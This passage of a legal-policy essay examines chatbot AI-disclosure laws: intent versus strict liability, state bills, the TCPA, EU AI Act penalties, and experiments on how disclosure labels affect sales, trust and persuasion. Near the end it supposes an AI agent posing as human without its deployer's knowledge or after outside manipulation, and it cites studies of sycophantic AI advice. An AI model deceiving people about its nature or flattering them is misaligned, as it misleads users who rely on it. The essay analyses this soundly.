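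If a thousand agencies each test Sophie, they pay a thousand times for much the same information. It would be cheaper to make the software company responsible for the design and the answers, and each agency responsible for leaving the notice in place and reporting confusion. That is a reason to divide the duty this way, whatever mental state the law requires. An intent rule would also spare the innocent agency, but it would leave nobody responsible for Sophie's answers.

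Oddly, under the European allocation, a small agency that buys Sophie owes no duty under Article 50(1), but one that builds its own chatbot and uses it under its own name becomes a provider and owes the whole duty. The guidelines give an in-house chatbot as an example. They soften this slightly by considering the resources of small and medium-sized providers when they recommend combining several kinds of notice.

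### The cost of different state laws

There doesn't seem to be an official estimate of what a chatbot notice costs businesses. California's published figures for AB 410 concern prosecutors and courts. Microsoft's support for that bill suggests that a large provider could afford the notice, but it is little evidence of whether a business with four employees could.

For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the burden of differing state laws is mostly the work of reading them. The software company could give Sophie an opening notice, sign every email "Sophie, AI assistant", and instruct it to answer honestly. That design would satisfy Maine's clear-notice requirement, probably qualify for Utah's safe harbour, and protect a deployer under SB 1001. It would also meet most of the EU guidelines. A lawyer has to work this out only once, and the company can then sell the same product everywhere.

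California's AB 1609 costs more to obey than a disclosure requirement alone, because very large businesses must also give customers a simple way to ask for a human, which means employing people to respond. That expense comes from a separate duty, so it shouldn't count against disclosure, and adding an intent element to the notice requirement wouldn't reduce it.

Compliance is harder for operators of companion chatbots because reminder intervals differ between states. In a conversation that lasts four and a quarter hours, New York requires one reminder after the opening notice. Washington requires one for an adult and four for a child, while California requires one for a child and none for an adult. Some bills propose half-hourly reminders, which would require eight.

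An operator spends no more to send eight reminders than to send one, but it is harder to know who should receive them. The operator can ask for each user's age and location, and so collect more personal data, or it can treat every user as a child in Washington. The second choice saves the operator work but interrupts adults every hour. Much of the burden of conflicting laws then falls on users, and businesses' estimates of compliance costs will not include it.

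### The sales that disclosure loses

The best-known evidence of a commercial cost comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019). In this experiment, more than 6,200 customers of a financial-services company received sales calls from either a human worker or a chatbot, assigned at random. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when it didn't disclose what it was, but purchases fell by about 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. Customers also ended the conversation sooner and rated the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

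If the concealed chatbot makes 100 sales, it would make about 20 with a notice at the start. An opponent of disclosure laws can count the 80 lost sales as the burden on business, while a supporter can count them as the gain from concealment, since these customers bought only because they didn't know they were talking to a chatbot.

Neither reading shows whether the customers were better off. The chatbot sold as well as the best staff, so some customers may have turned down a product that suited them because of a prejudice against machines. Others may have had a good reason to want a person, such as being able to hold someone to a promise. The experiment measured purchases but not whether customers regretted their decisions, so its results don't show how many were in each group.

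The result weakens a seller's position when the FTC asks whether a fact was material to buyers, because the seller can't easily claim both that an AI notice would ruin its business and that customers don't care whether they are talking to an AI. The more business a seller loses by disclosing, the stronger the evidence that customers wanted to know.

The finding also dates from 2019, when far fewer people had talked to a capable AI, and the chatbot followed a highly structured script. Nobody seems to have published a replication on sales calls with a modern voice model. Later experiments have mostly measured trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews 13 preregistered experiments (ones whose plans were published before data collection) with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among people who already suspected it. The agency may lose some credit checks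 if trust falls, but nobody can convert a loss of trust into a number of sales.

Other results suggest that the penalty depends on context. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and described them as written by either a human or an AI. The AI description lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of both. Flat-hunters face a similar mix today, because some agencies employ people to answer emails and others use software.

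An intent requirement can put businesses that disclose at a disadvantage. Suppose two agencies use identical chatbots and only one adds a notice. If the notice puts people off, that agency loses customers to its rival. Under an intent rule, the rival can lawfully keep this advantage as long as its manager never meant to mislead anyone. A duty to disclose regardless of intent removes the advantage, though both agencies may still lose customers to a third that uses human staff instead of chatbots.

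### Can people tell without being told?

A notice helps only people who don't already know. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 300 participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine simultaneously, then chose which was human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. A character can therefore make a model more convincing as well as less likely to disclose that it is an AI.

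These participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it, while a flat-hunter writing to Sophie has no reason to be suspicious. But the test used a character written to fool people, and a lettings assistant that replies in three seconds at midnight may reveal that it is a machine. AI-generated speech is also hard to recognise. *RealityTest* cites an experiment in which listeners correctly identified it only 60% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%.

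*RealityTest* also surveyed 503 people in the UK. Nearly 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. This figure doesn't measure how many were wrong, and it leaves out people who were completely fooled and so never had any doubt.

Utah's rule for ordinary businesses depends on a clear question, so it will probably miss many people who want to know whether they are talking to an AI. In the survey of questions, only 31% of participants asked directly, even though the researchers had told them to find out. Others asked whether the speaker was married or could make a video call, and some asked nothing about identity. People were less direct in dating conversations, probably because the question would insult a real match.

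### Does knowing make AI less persuasive?

The experiments provide little evidence that people are more careful once they know they are dealing with an AI, although many supporters of disclosure hope they will be.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This effect differed by 0.11 points between participants who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label may have had an effect too small for the study to detect, but it very probably didn't reduce the message's influence by more than about a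 fifth.

This is a fair test of disclosure, because the label told many participants something new. Without it, 39% thought a human had written the message and only 31% correctly thought an AI had. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet they were persuaded just as much as the others. But a single written message about a policy they had barely considered is quite different from a week of emails with Sophie, whom the recipient might come to like.

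Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested live conversations, in the last week of July 2026. They randomly divided 1,500 UK adults between three versions of the same chatbot, which argued for a policy:

- With no label, it moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100.
- With a prominent AI label before and during the chat, it moved them by 13.1 points.
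- With the label and a statement of its purpose and instructions, it moved them by 6.3 points.

The AI label made no meaningful difference, while the statement of purpose roughly halved the effect. But 98–99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The experiment therefore shows that telling people what they already know changes little. It didn't test what would happen if the chatbot passed as human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier study by Boissin and colleagues that varied whether people believed they were talking to an AI and found that the AI was about equally persuasive either way.

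In a third experiment, on flattering advice, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) divided 2,610 people between no label and three labels of increasing severity. The plainest label, which said only that AI was involved, had no detectable effect on what people thought of the AI, including how likely they were to use it again. Labels that warned of flattery lowered trust a little but had limited effect on whether people followed the advice. Similarly, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

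These results weaken both the claim that AI notices protect people from manipulation and the claim that they ruin a deployer's business. If a label doesn't make a chatbot less persuasive or likeable, an honest deployer loses little by using one. Luo and colleagues' sales calls remain the main exception, perhaps because customers thought they were talking to a person, or because they could hang up. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so the researchers couldn't measure how many people a label would have driven away at the start.

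A legislator who mainly worries about manipulation might therefore require a chatbot to disclose its purpose. "I am an AI, and the agency has told me to sell you a credit check" would be more useful to someone looking for a flat than "I am an AI" alone. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that such a statement depends on what the deployer chooses to report. A regulator would have to check the statement against the chatbot's instructions, so this requirement would be harder to enforce than a bare AI notice.

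### Do people stop noticing?

People notice a single prominent label. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of those who saw the AI label remembered it afterwards. But 29.5% of those who had seen no label also remembered one, so neither deployers nor prosecutors should rely on customers' recollections to prove whether a deployer complied.

Nobody seems to have tested the repeated reminders that several states now require every three hours. The nearest evidence comes from browser security warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), whom Gausen and colleagues cite on this point, recorded over 25 million of these warnings in two web browsers. Users clicked past about 70% of one browser's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of the other's. They clicked past even fewer warnings about malicious software. So people don't ignore every warning they see often, and design makes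 a large difference. A browser warning blocks the page until the user responds, though, whereas a line in a chat window is easy to scroll past.

A companion-chatbot reminder may still help by interrupting a user's immersion, but the experiments on persuasion and flattery didn't test this. A legislature that wants reminders could require operators to report how long users stay after seeing one. It might then learn whether hourly reminders achieve more than reminders every three hours or only annoy users more.

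Notices can also affect how people see messages that don't carry them. When platforms put credibility warnings on only some disputed posts, readers find the unmarked posts more believable, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. The effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. Similarly, if honest businesses label their chatbots, a flat-hunter may become more likely to assume that "Sophie", a fake agency's unlabelled chatbot, is a person.

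The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the opposite prediction about AB 410. It accepted that criminals probably wouldn't disclose their bots, but thought that seeing businesses' notices would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. Both effects are possible at once. Experiments support the false reassurance effect, though they tested warnings about disputed content, not bot notices. The greater care the committee expected is so far only a prediction.

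### Where is a duty worth its cost?

If notices do little good on average, that most weakens the case for requiring them everywhere. A universal duty would cover a museum chatbot that tells visitors the opening hours, as well as a poet whose work the notice may spoil. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for beauty and meaning when the label said that an AI had made them. The label therefore harms the artist, while readers of a harmless poem gain little from it beyond knowing that AI was used.

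A duty limited to sales is easier to defend, because Luo and colleagues found that disclosure had a large effect on what people bought. The case for covering financial and medical advice is less certain. A plain AI label didn't change how people judged a flattering AI, but those users probably already knew it was an AI. A patient who believes Diep's neurosurgeon is real thinks the advice rests on years of operations, and correcting that belief could matter a great deal. The evidence that notices help is thinnest for companionship, so the case for a duty there rests on the risk to people who become attached.

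None of this disproves the argument that people have a right to know. A flat-hunter can reasonably want to know that Sophie is software even if she would rent the same flat either way, just as she might want to know that a letter of sympathy came from a template. But a legislator who relies on that argument should admit that it is about respect for her, because the evidence falls well short of showing that the notice will protect her from manipulation.

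The duty to answer truthfully costs more than an opening notice, because the deployer or provider has to test and monitor the model, but it helps people who have shown they want the information. It also lets the poet keep her readers guessing until one of them sincerely asks. A legislature could therefore require honest answers from nearly every chatbot, with a due-diligence defence, and require an opening notice only for sales, advice and companionship, where too few people would think to ask.

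## Should fault matter to the duty or only to the penalty?

A lawmaker can require a notice regardless of intent and consider intent only when setting the penalty. Suppose one agency's manager told Sophie to pose as a colleague, while another agency lost its notice in a software update. Both agencies would have to restore the notice, but the first would pay a much larger penalty.

This compromise answers much of the argument from *Morissette*, because a court would call someone a deceiver only after hearing proof that she was one. It also lets the court order the notice restored before anyone has searched the manager's emails for evidence of intent. The main risk is that the basic penalty, which requires no proof of fault, can still grow very large when a chatbot has thousands of conversations.

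### The American robocall law

Congress passed a law of this kind for telephone calls in 1991. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) forbids using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile and home phones unless the person called has agreed beforehand, with exceptions such as emergencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for her actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. She doesn't have to show that the caller meant any harm. If the court finds that the caller acted "willfully or knowingly", it may up to triple the award, so $500 could become $1,500.

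The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the TCPA, can also impose fines. A caller who intended the violation can owe up to $10,000 on top of the ordinary fine. The FCC has four years to pursue an intentional violation but only one year for any other. An AI-disclosure law could usefully copy the longer deadline for intentional violations, since an operator who hides a bot on purpose will probably escape notice for longer.

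The $500 rule on artificial voices contains no defence of reasonable care. A neighbouring rule, on sales calls to numbers on the national do-not-call register, gives a caller a defence if it has "established and implemented, with due care, reasonable practices and procedures" to prevent such calls. The award under that rule is also *up to* $500, so a court can give less. The difference makes some sense, because a company always knows whether it is using a recorded voice, but its copy of the register may be out of date. Similarly, a company knows whether its chatbot opens with a notice, but it may not know what the chatbot will say later.

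The words "willfully or knowingly" would be ambiguous in a chatbot law, because American courts disagree about whether they require a caller to know that it is breaking the law or only that it is making the calls. The letting agency always knows that Sophie is software, so the looser reading could triple the penalty for nearly every missing notice. A drafter should therefore specify what the deployer has to know.

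### AI voices after *McLaughlin*

The TCPA already applies to some AI calls. In January 2024, a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. Weeks later, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial" because no person is speaking. It made no exception for an AI that converses like a live agent. If Sophie phones flat-hunters to sell credit checks without their written consent, the agency could owe $500 a call.

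The TCPA, however, requires consent rather than disclosure of AI. Under the FCC's ruling, someone looking for a flat who has agreed to automated calls has no right to be told that Sophie is an AI, although the call must identify the business responsible. The FCC later proposed transparency requirements for AI-generated calls and texts.

The Supreme Court made the FCC's ruling less secure in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025). McLaughlin had sued over faxed advertisements on behalf of everyone who received them, including people who used online fax services. In 2019 the FCC ruled that the TCPA didn't cover online faxes. The trial court thought it had to follow that ruling, so it dropped those people from the class. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. A trial court hearing an enforcement case must now interpret the statute for itself, giving the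 agency's view only "appropriate respect".

A judge could therefore decide that the TCPA doesn't cover AI voices, even while the FCC's ruling remains in place. Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims* describes a similar disagreement about text messages. In February 2026 a federal court in Georgia dismissed a claim over texts from 1-800-Flowers. According to *TCPA Tracker* (2026), the court examined the question with "fresh eyes" and asked what "telephone call" meant when Congress passed the law. A court in Illinois also interpreted the statute for itself but let a similar claim against a car dealership continue (Orrick, 2026).

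The argument for covering AI voices should be stronger than the one for texts, even under the Georgia court's approach. Machines could already produce speech in 1991, and it is natural to call a machine's voice artificial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also said in 2023 that the phrase includes a humanlike sound originated by AI. That remark wasn't necessary to the decision, because the case was about texts, but it didn't depend on the FCC's ruling.

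Callers may do better by arguing about when the voice starts. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the voice rules regulate only how a call is made or initiated, so a text containing a video that the recipient had to play herself didn't break them, according to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026). Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes a 2025 case in which the court also found no violation, because a live operator made the call and the recording played partway through.

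Suppose an employee of the letting agency phones a flat-hunter, says hello and hands the call to the AI, Sophie. The agency could fairly argue that the TCPA doesn't apply. The FCC takes a stricter view of calls in which a live agent selects recordings, but trial courts no longer have to follow that view. A disclosure law can avoid this gap by requiring a notice when the AI starts talking, whoever started the call.

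### What class actions do to a $500 penalty

The TCPA counts each violation separately and sets no limit on the total a private plaintiff can recover. Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026) describes a man who sued a convenience-store chain and a marketing company over 350 texts. He was suing only for himself, but at $500 per text he could recover up to $175,000 under the TCPA, or $525,000 if the companies acted wilfully, which is a lot of money for 350 annoying texts.

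A fixed award without proof of fault suits class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, because nobody has to prove what each person lost or what the caller was thinking. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a company selling weight-loss products had made about 1.85 million unlawful prerecorded calls, which came to $925 million at $500 each. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether the total was severe enough to violate the Constitution.

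Raising the award for wilful callers did nothing to keep that figure down, since $500 was already the minimum. The higher award may make little difference in smaller cases too. A company facing a ruinous total has a strong reason to settle, and if it settles, no judge decides how blameworthy it was. A company that goes to court gains little by proving that it was careful, so it argues instead about whether a text counts as a call.

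Chatbot laws that allow private suits and set a fixed sum per violation could have the same problem. California's SB 243 lets a companion chatbot user who has suffered an injury in fact recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The injury requirement should exclude some claims. But operators usually keep chat logs, so violations may be easier to count than they were with old telephone records.

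### Fines under the EU AI Act

The EU limits each fine but leaves the amount to the authorities. The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, caps fines for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two. If Sophie's software company has a turnover of €2 million, a fine can't exceed €60,000, however many people she wrote to.

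Under Article 99, authorities must consider all relevant circumstances when they decide whether to fine a company and how much. The listed factors include "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement", how many people it affected, what the company gained, what technical and organisational measures it had taken, and whether it reported the infringement itself. A company whose notice failed despite careful testing therefore has several reasons to ask for a small fine or none. Article 99 doesn't specify whether an authority may fine a company that acted neither intentionally nor negligently.

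Fault matters to the penalty under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach (Pingen, 2024, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*). The fault doesn't have to be a director's, because the conduct of anyone acting on the company's behalf counts. The case concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company that contested a fine of more than €14 million for storing tenants' personal data longer than necessary.

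There is a good case for requiring intent or negligence for fines under Article 50 too. Like the AI Act, the GDPR lists intent and negligence among the factors for a fine without stating that a fine requires either, and the Court still held that it does. Fines under the AI Act can be just as heavy. A lawyer for the software company could reasonably argue that the EU should use clearer words if it wants to punish a blameless firm. Legislators also had a chance to reject the Court's approach, since the AI Act became law six months after the judgment, but this point is fairly weak because they had reached political agreement on the Act within days of the judgment.

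The case against relies on differences between the AI Act and the GDPR. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* notes that the AI Act expressly requires intent or negligence before the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model. Article 99 has no such wording, which suggests that legislators left out a fault requirement deliberately. The Court also relied partly on a GDPR clause about companies that "intentionally or negligently" breach several provisions, and Article 99 has no similar clause. National laws might also differ, because Article 99 requires member states to lay down the rules on penalties.

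The Court would probably require at least negligence, because it inferred that requirement from a very similar list of factors in *Deutsche Wohnen*. But that judgment decided the point only for the GDPR. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 leave the question open, repeating only that intent and negligence are factors in deciding whether to impose a fine.

Whether fault matters to the duty or only to the penalty would make little difference to most offenders. A software company that sells a chatbot called Sophie with no notice, for example, would almost certainly be negligent. The distinction would matter if an overnight update that no careful company could have prevented caused the breach. If a fine requires fault, the company pays nothing, much as it would under a due-diligence defence.

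*Deutsche Wohnen* wouldn't prevent an authority from ordering the company to fix the chatbot. Article 99 allows warnings and non-monetary measures, and the authorities that enforce Article 50 can also use the EU's product rules to make companies correct non-compliant products. An authority could require the software company to restore Sophie's notice the next morning, even if it could never fine the company. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority, so a flat-hunter could start the process without knowing why the notice was missing.

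### Penalties and cure periods

The table compares what a missing disclosure can cost. It leaves out lawyers' fees and penalties under other laws.

| Law | Money | What difference does fault make? |
|---|---|---|
| TCPA, artificial-voice calls, private suits | $500 per violation, or actual loss if greater | Up to three times as much if wilful or knowing |
| Utah, SB 226 | Fine of up to $2,500 per violation, plus repayment of proceeds | None stated, but breaching an order costs up to $5,000 per violation |
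| California, AB 410 (not enacted) | $1,000 per violation | None stated |
| California, SB 243 | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | None stated |
| Maine, section 1500-DD | Repayment of losses, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation | Civil penalties only for intentional violations or for breaching an injunction |
| EU, Article 50 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | A factor in every fine, and perhaps a condition |

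Maine's law comes closest to the compromise. A court needs no proof of intent to order a trader to stop and repay customers' losses, but the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act reserves civil penalties for intentional violations and breaches of an injunction. The lack of a due-diligence defence is therefore less harsh than it looks. After a faulty update, a court would probably order the agency to restore Sophie's notice and repay any losses, but not impose a civil penalty.

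AB 410 set a penalty "of" $1,000, not "up to" $1,000, so a manager who ordered a deception would have owed the same as one whose update failed. The bill also had no cap or cure period. Public lawyers could have asked for an injunction instead of money, so the outcome would have depended heavily on their restraint.

The Utah Legislature gave courts more choice. A court can fine a business less than $2,500, or make it give up the money it received through the violation and pass that money to the people it injured. Breaching an order costs more than breaching the original duty. This serves some of the purpose of an intent element, because anyone who has received an order can hardly claim not to have known about the missing notice.

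Texas's AI act includes a cure period. The attorney general has to send written notice of a violation and wait 60 days before suing, and can't sue if the recipient fixes the problem and confirms this in writing. A cure period suits the government agencies that the disclosure duty covers, since taxpayers would pay their fines. It would work much less well against fraud, because a business could hide its bots until the letter arrived, add a disclosure within 60 days, and keep what it had earned. The disclosure would also do nothing for people who had already finished their conversations. A drafter could avoid this by offering the cure period only to deployers who didn't know that the disclosure was missing.

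### Making the penalty large enough

Suppose the letting agency earns an extra $1 per conversation on average by hiding that Sophie is an AI. If each credit check sells for $40, that is one extra sale in every 40 conversations. This effect seems small compared with the fall in sales that Luo and colleagues found when a chatbot disclosed what it was.

If the penalty is $1,000 and the chance of paying it for any one conversation is *p*, the agency expects to lose $1,000 × *p* per conversation. Concealment pays if this is less than $1, which happens when *p* is below 0.1%.

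If concealment gains a company $1 per conversation, a $1,000 penalty deters it only when the chance of being penalized is above 0.1%. Nobody knows the real chance, but it could easily be lower, since SB 1001 produced no publicly known case in more than seven years. Tripling the penalty for deliberate concealment lowers the break-even chance to about 0.033%. If the real chance is one in 100,000, the penalty would have to be more than $100,000 per conversation. Catching more offenders would usually make more sense, and it is easier when the duty doesn't require intent.

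### Keeping accidents affordable

A large company might run its chatbot honestly and still have a disclosure banner that fails in 1% of a million conversations, perhaps because of a fault in one browser. At $1,000 each, the penalties for those 10,000 unlabelled conversations would total $10 million. If not disclosing the AI is also worth $1 per conversation to this company, it would gain $10,000 by accident and pay a thousand times that in penalties.

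The total penalty depends heavily on how the law counts violations. Suppose the banner failed for five days and affected 6,000 people, while another company deliberately hid its chatbot for a year, in a million conversations with 600,000 people, and gained $1 million. The table applies a penalty of $1,000 per violation to both companies.

| Violations counted by | Accidental failure | Deliberate concealment |
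|---|---|---|
| Conversation | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Person | $6 million | $600 million |
| Day | $5,000 | $365,000 |

If violations are counted by day, a company can afford the penalty for an accident, but a deliberate deceiver still profits because it gains $1 million and pays $365,000, even if the regulator is certain to catch it. Counting by person barely helps in this example, though it would help a companion app whose users return every night. If a law specifies only a penalty "per violation", a judge could have to choose between $5,000 and $10 million for the same broken banner.

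A due-diligence defence deals with the accident better. The company would pay nothing if it showed that it had tested the banner on common browsers before each update, sampled live conversations, and repaired the fault promptly. The deceiver couldn't use the defence, so concealment would be no more profitable. But courts would have to ask for records. The TCPA's do-not-call rule is a good model because the caller must have implemented its procedures as well as established them, so a policy that nobody follows isn't enough.

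The defence doesn't help a company that was slightly careless, such as one that forgot to test one browser. Ten million dollars is still too much for that mistake. A legislature could limit the total to $100,000 for any one defect, unless the deployer knew the notice was missing. The careless company would pay ten times what it gained, while a deliberate deceiver would still face $1,000 per conversation.

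If the cap protected everyone, the deceiver could treat $100,000 as a cost of doing business. The EU's lower ceiling for small companies has this problem. If Sophie's software company has a turnover of €2 million and concealment adds 5% to its sales, it takes in an extra €100,000 but can be fined at most €60,000. Utah's power to take back the proceeds would help. A large fine won't do much to deter an operator with few assets, because it can't pay more than it owns. Personal liability for whoever ordered the deception might deter it more.

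A prosecutor who wants to lift the cap on the penalty has to prove what the deployer knew, which can be difficult. Failing to do so matters less than it would under SB 1001, because the court can still impose a capped penalty and order the deployer to restore the notice.

This design also gives sensible results when an AI agent poses as a human. If the manager ordered it, the penalty has no cap. If the agent did it without anyone at the agency knowing, the cap applies until the manager reads the summary and decides to do nothing. If an outsider manipulated the agent, a careful agency can use the due-diligence defence.

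The poet knows that her bot has no label, so a law that punishes knowing violations more severely would treat her as one of the worst offenders, even if her poems have harmed nobody. Grading the penalty by fault would therefore not protect her the way an exemption from the duty would.
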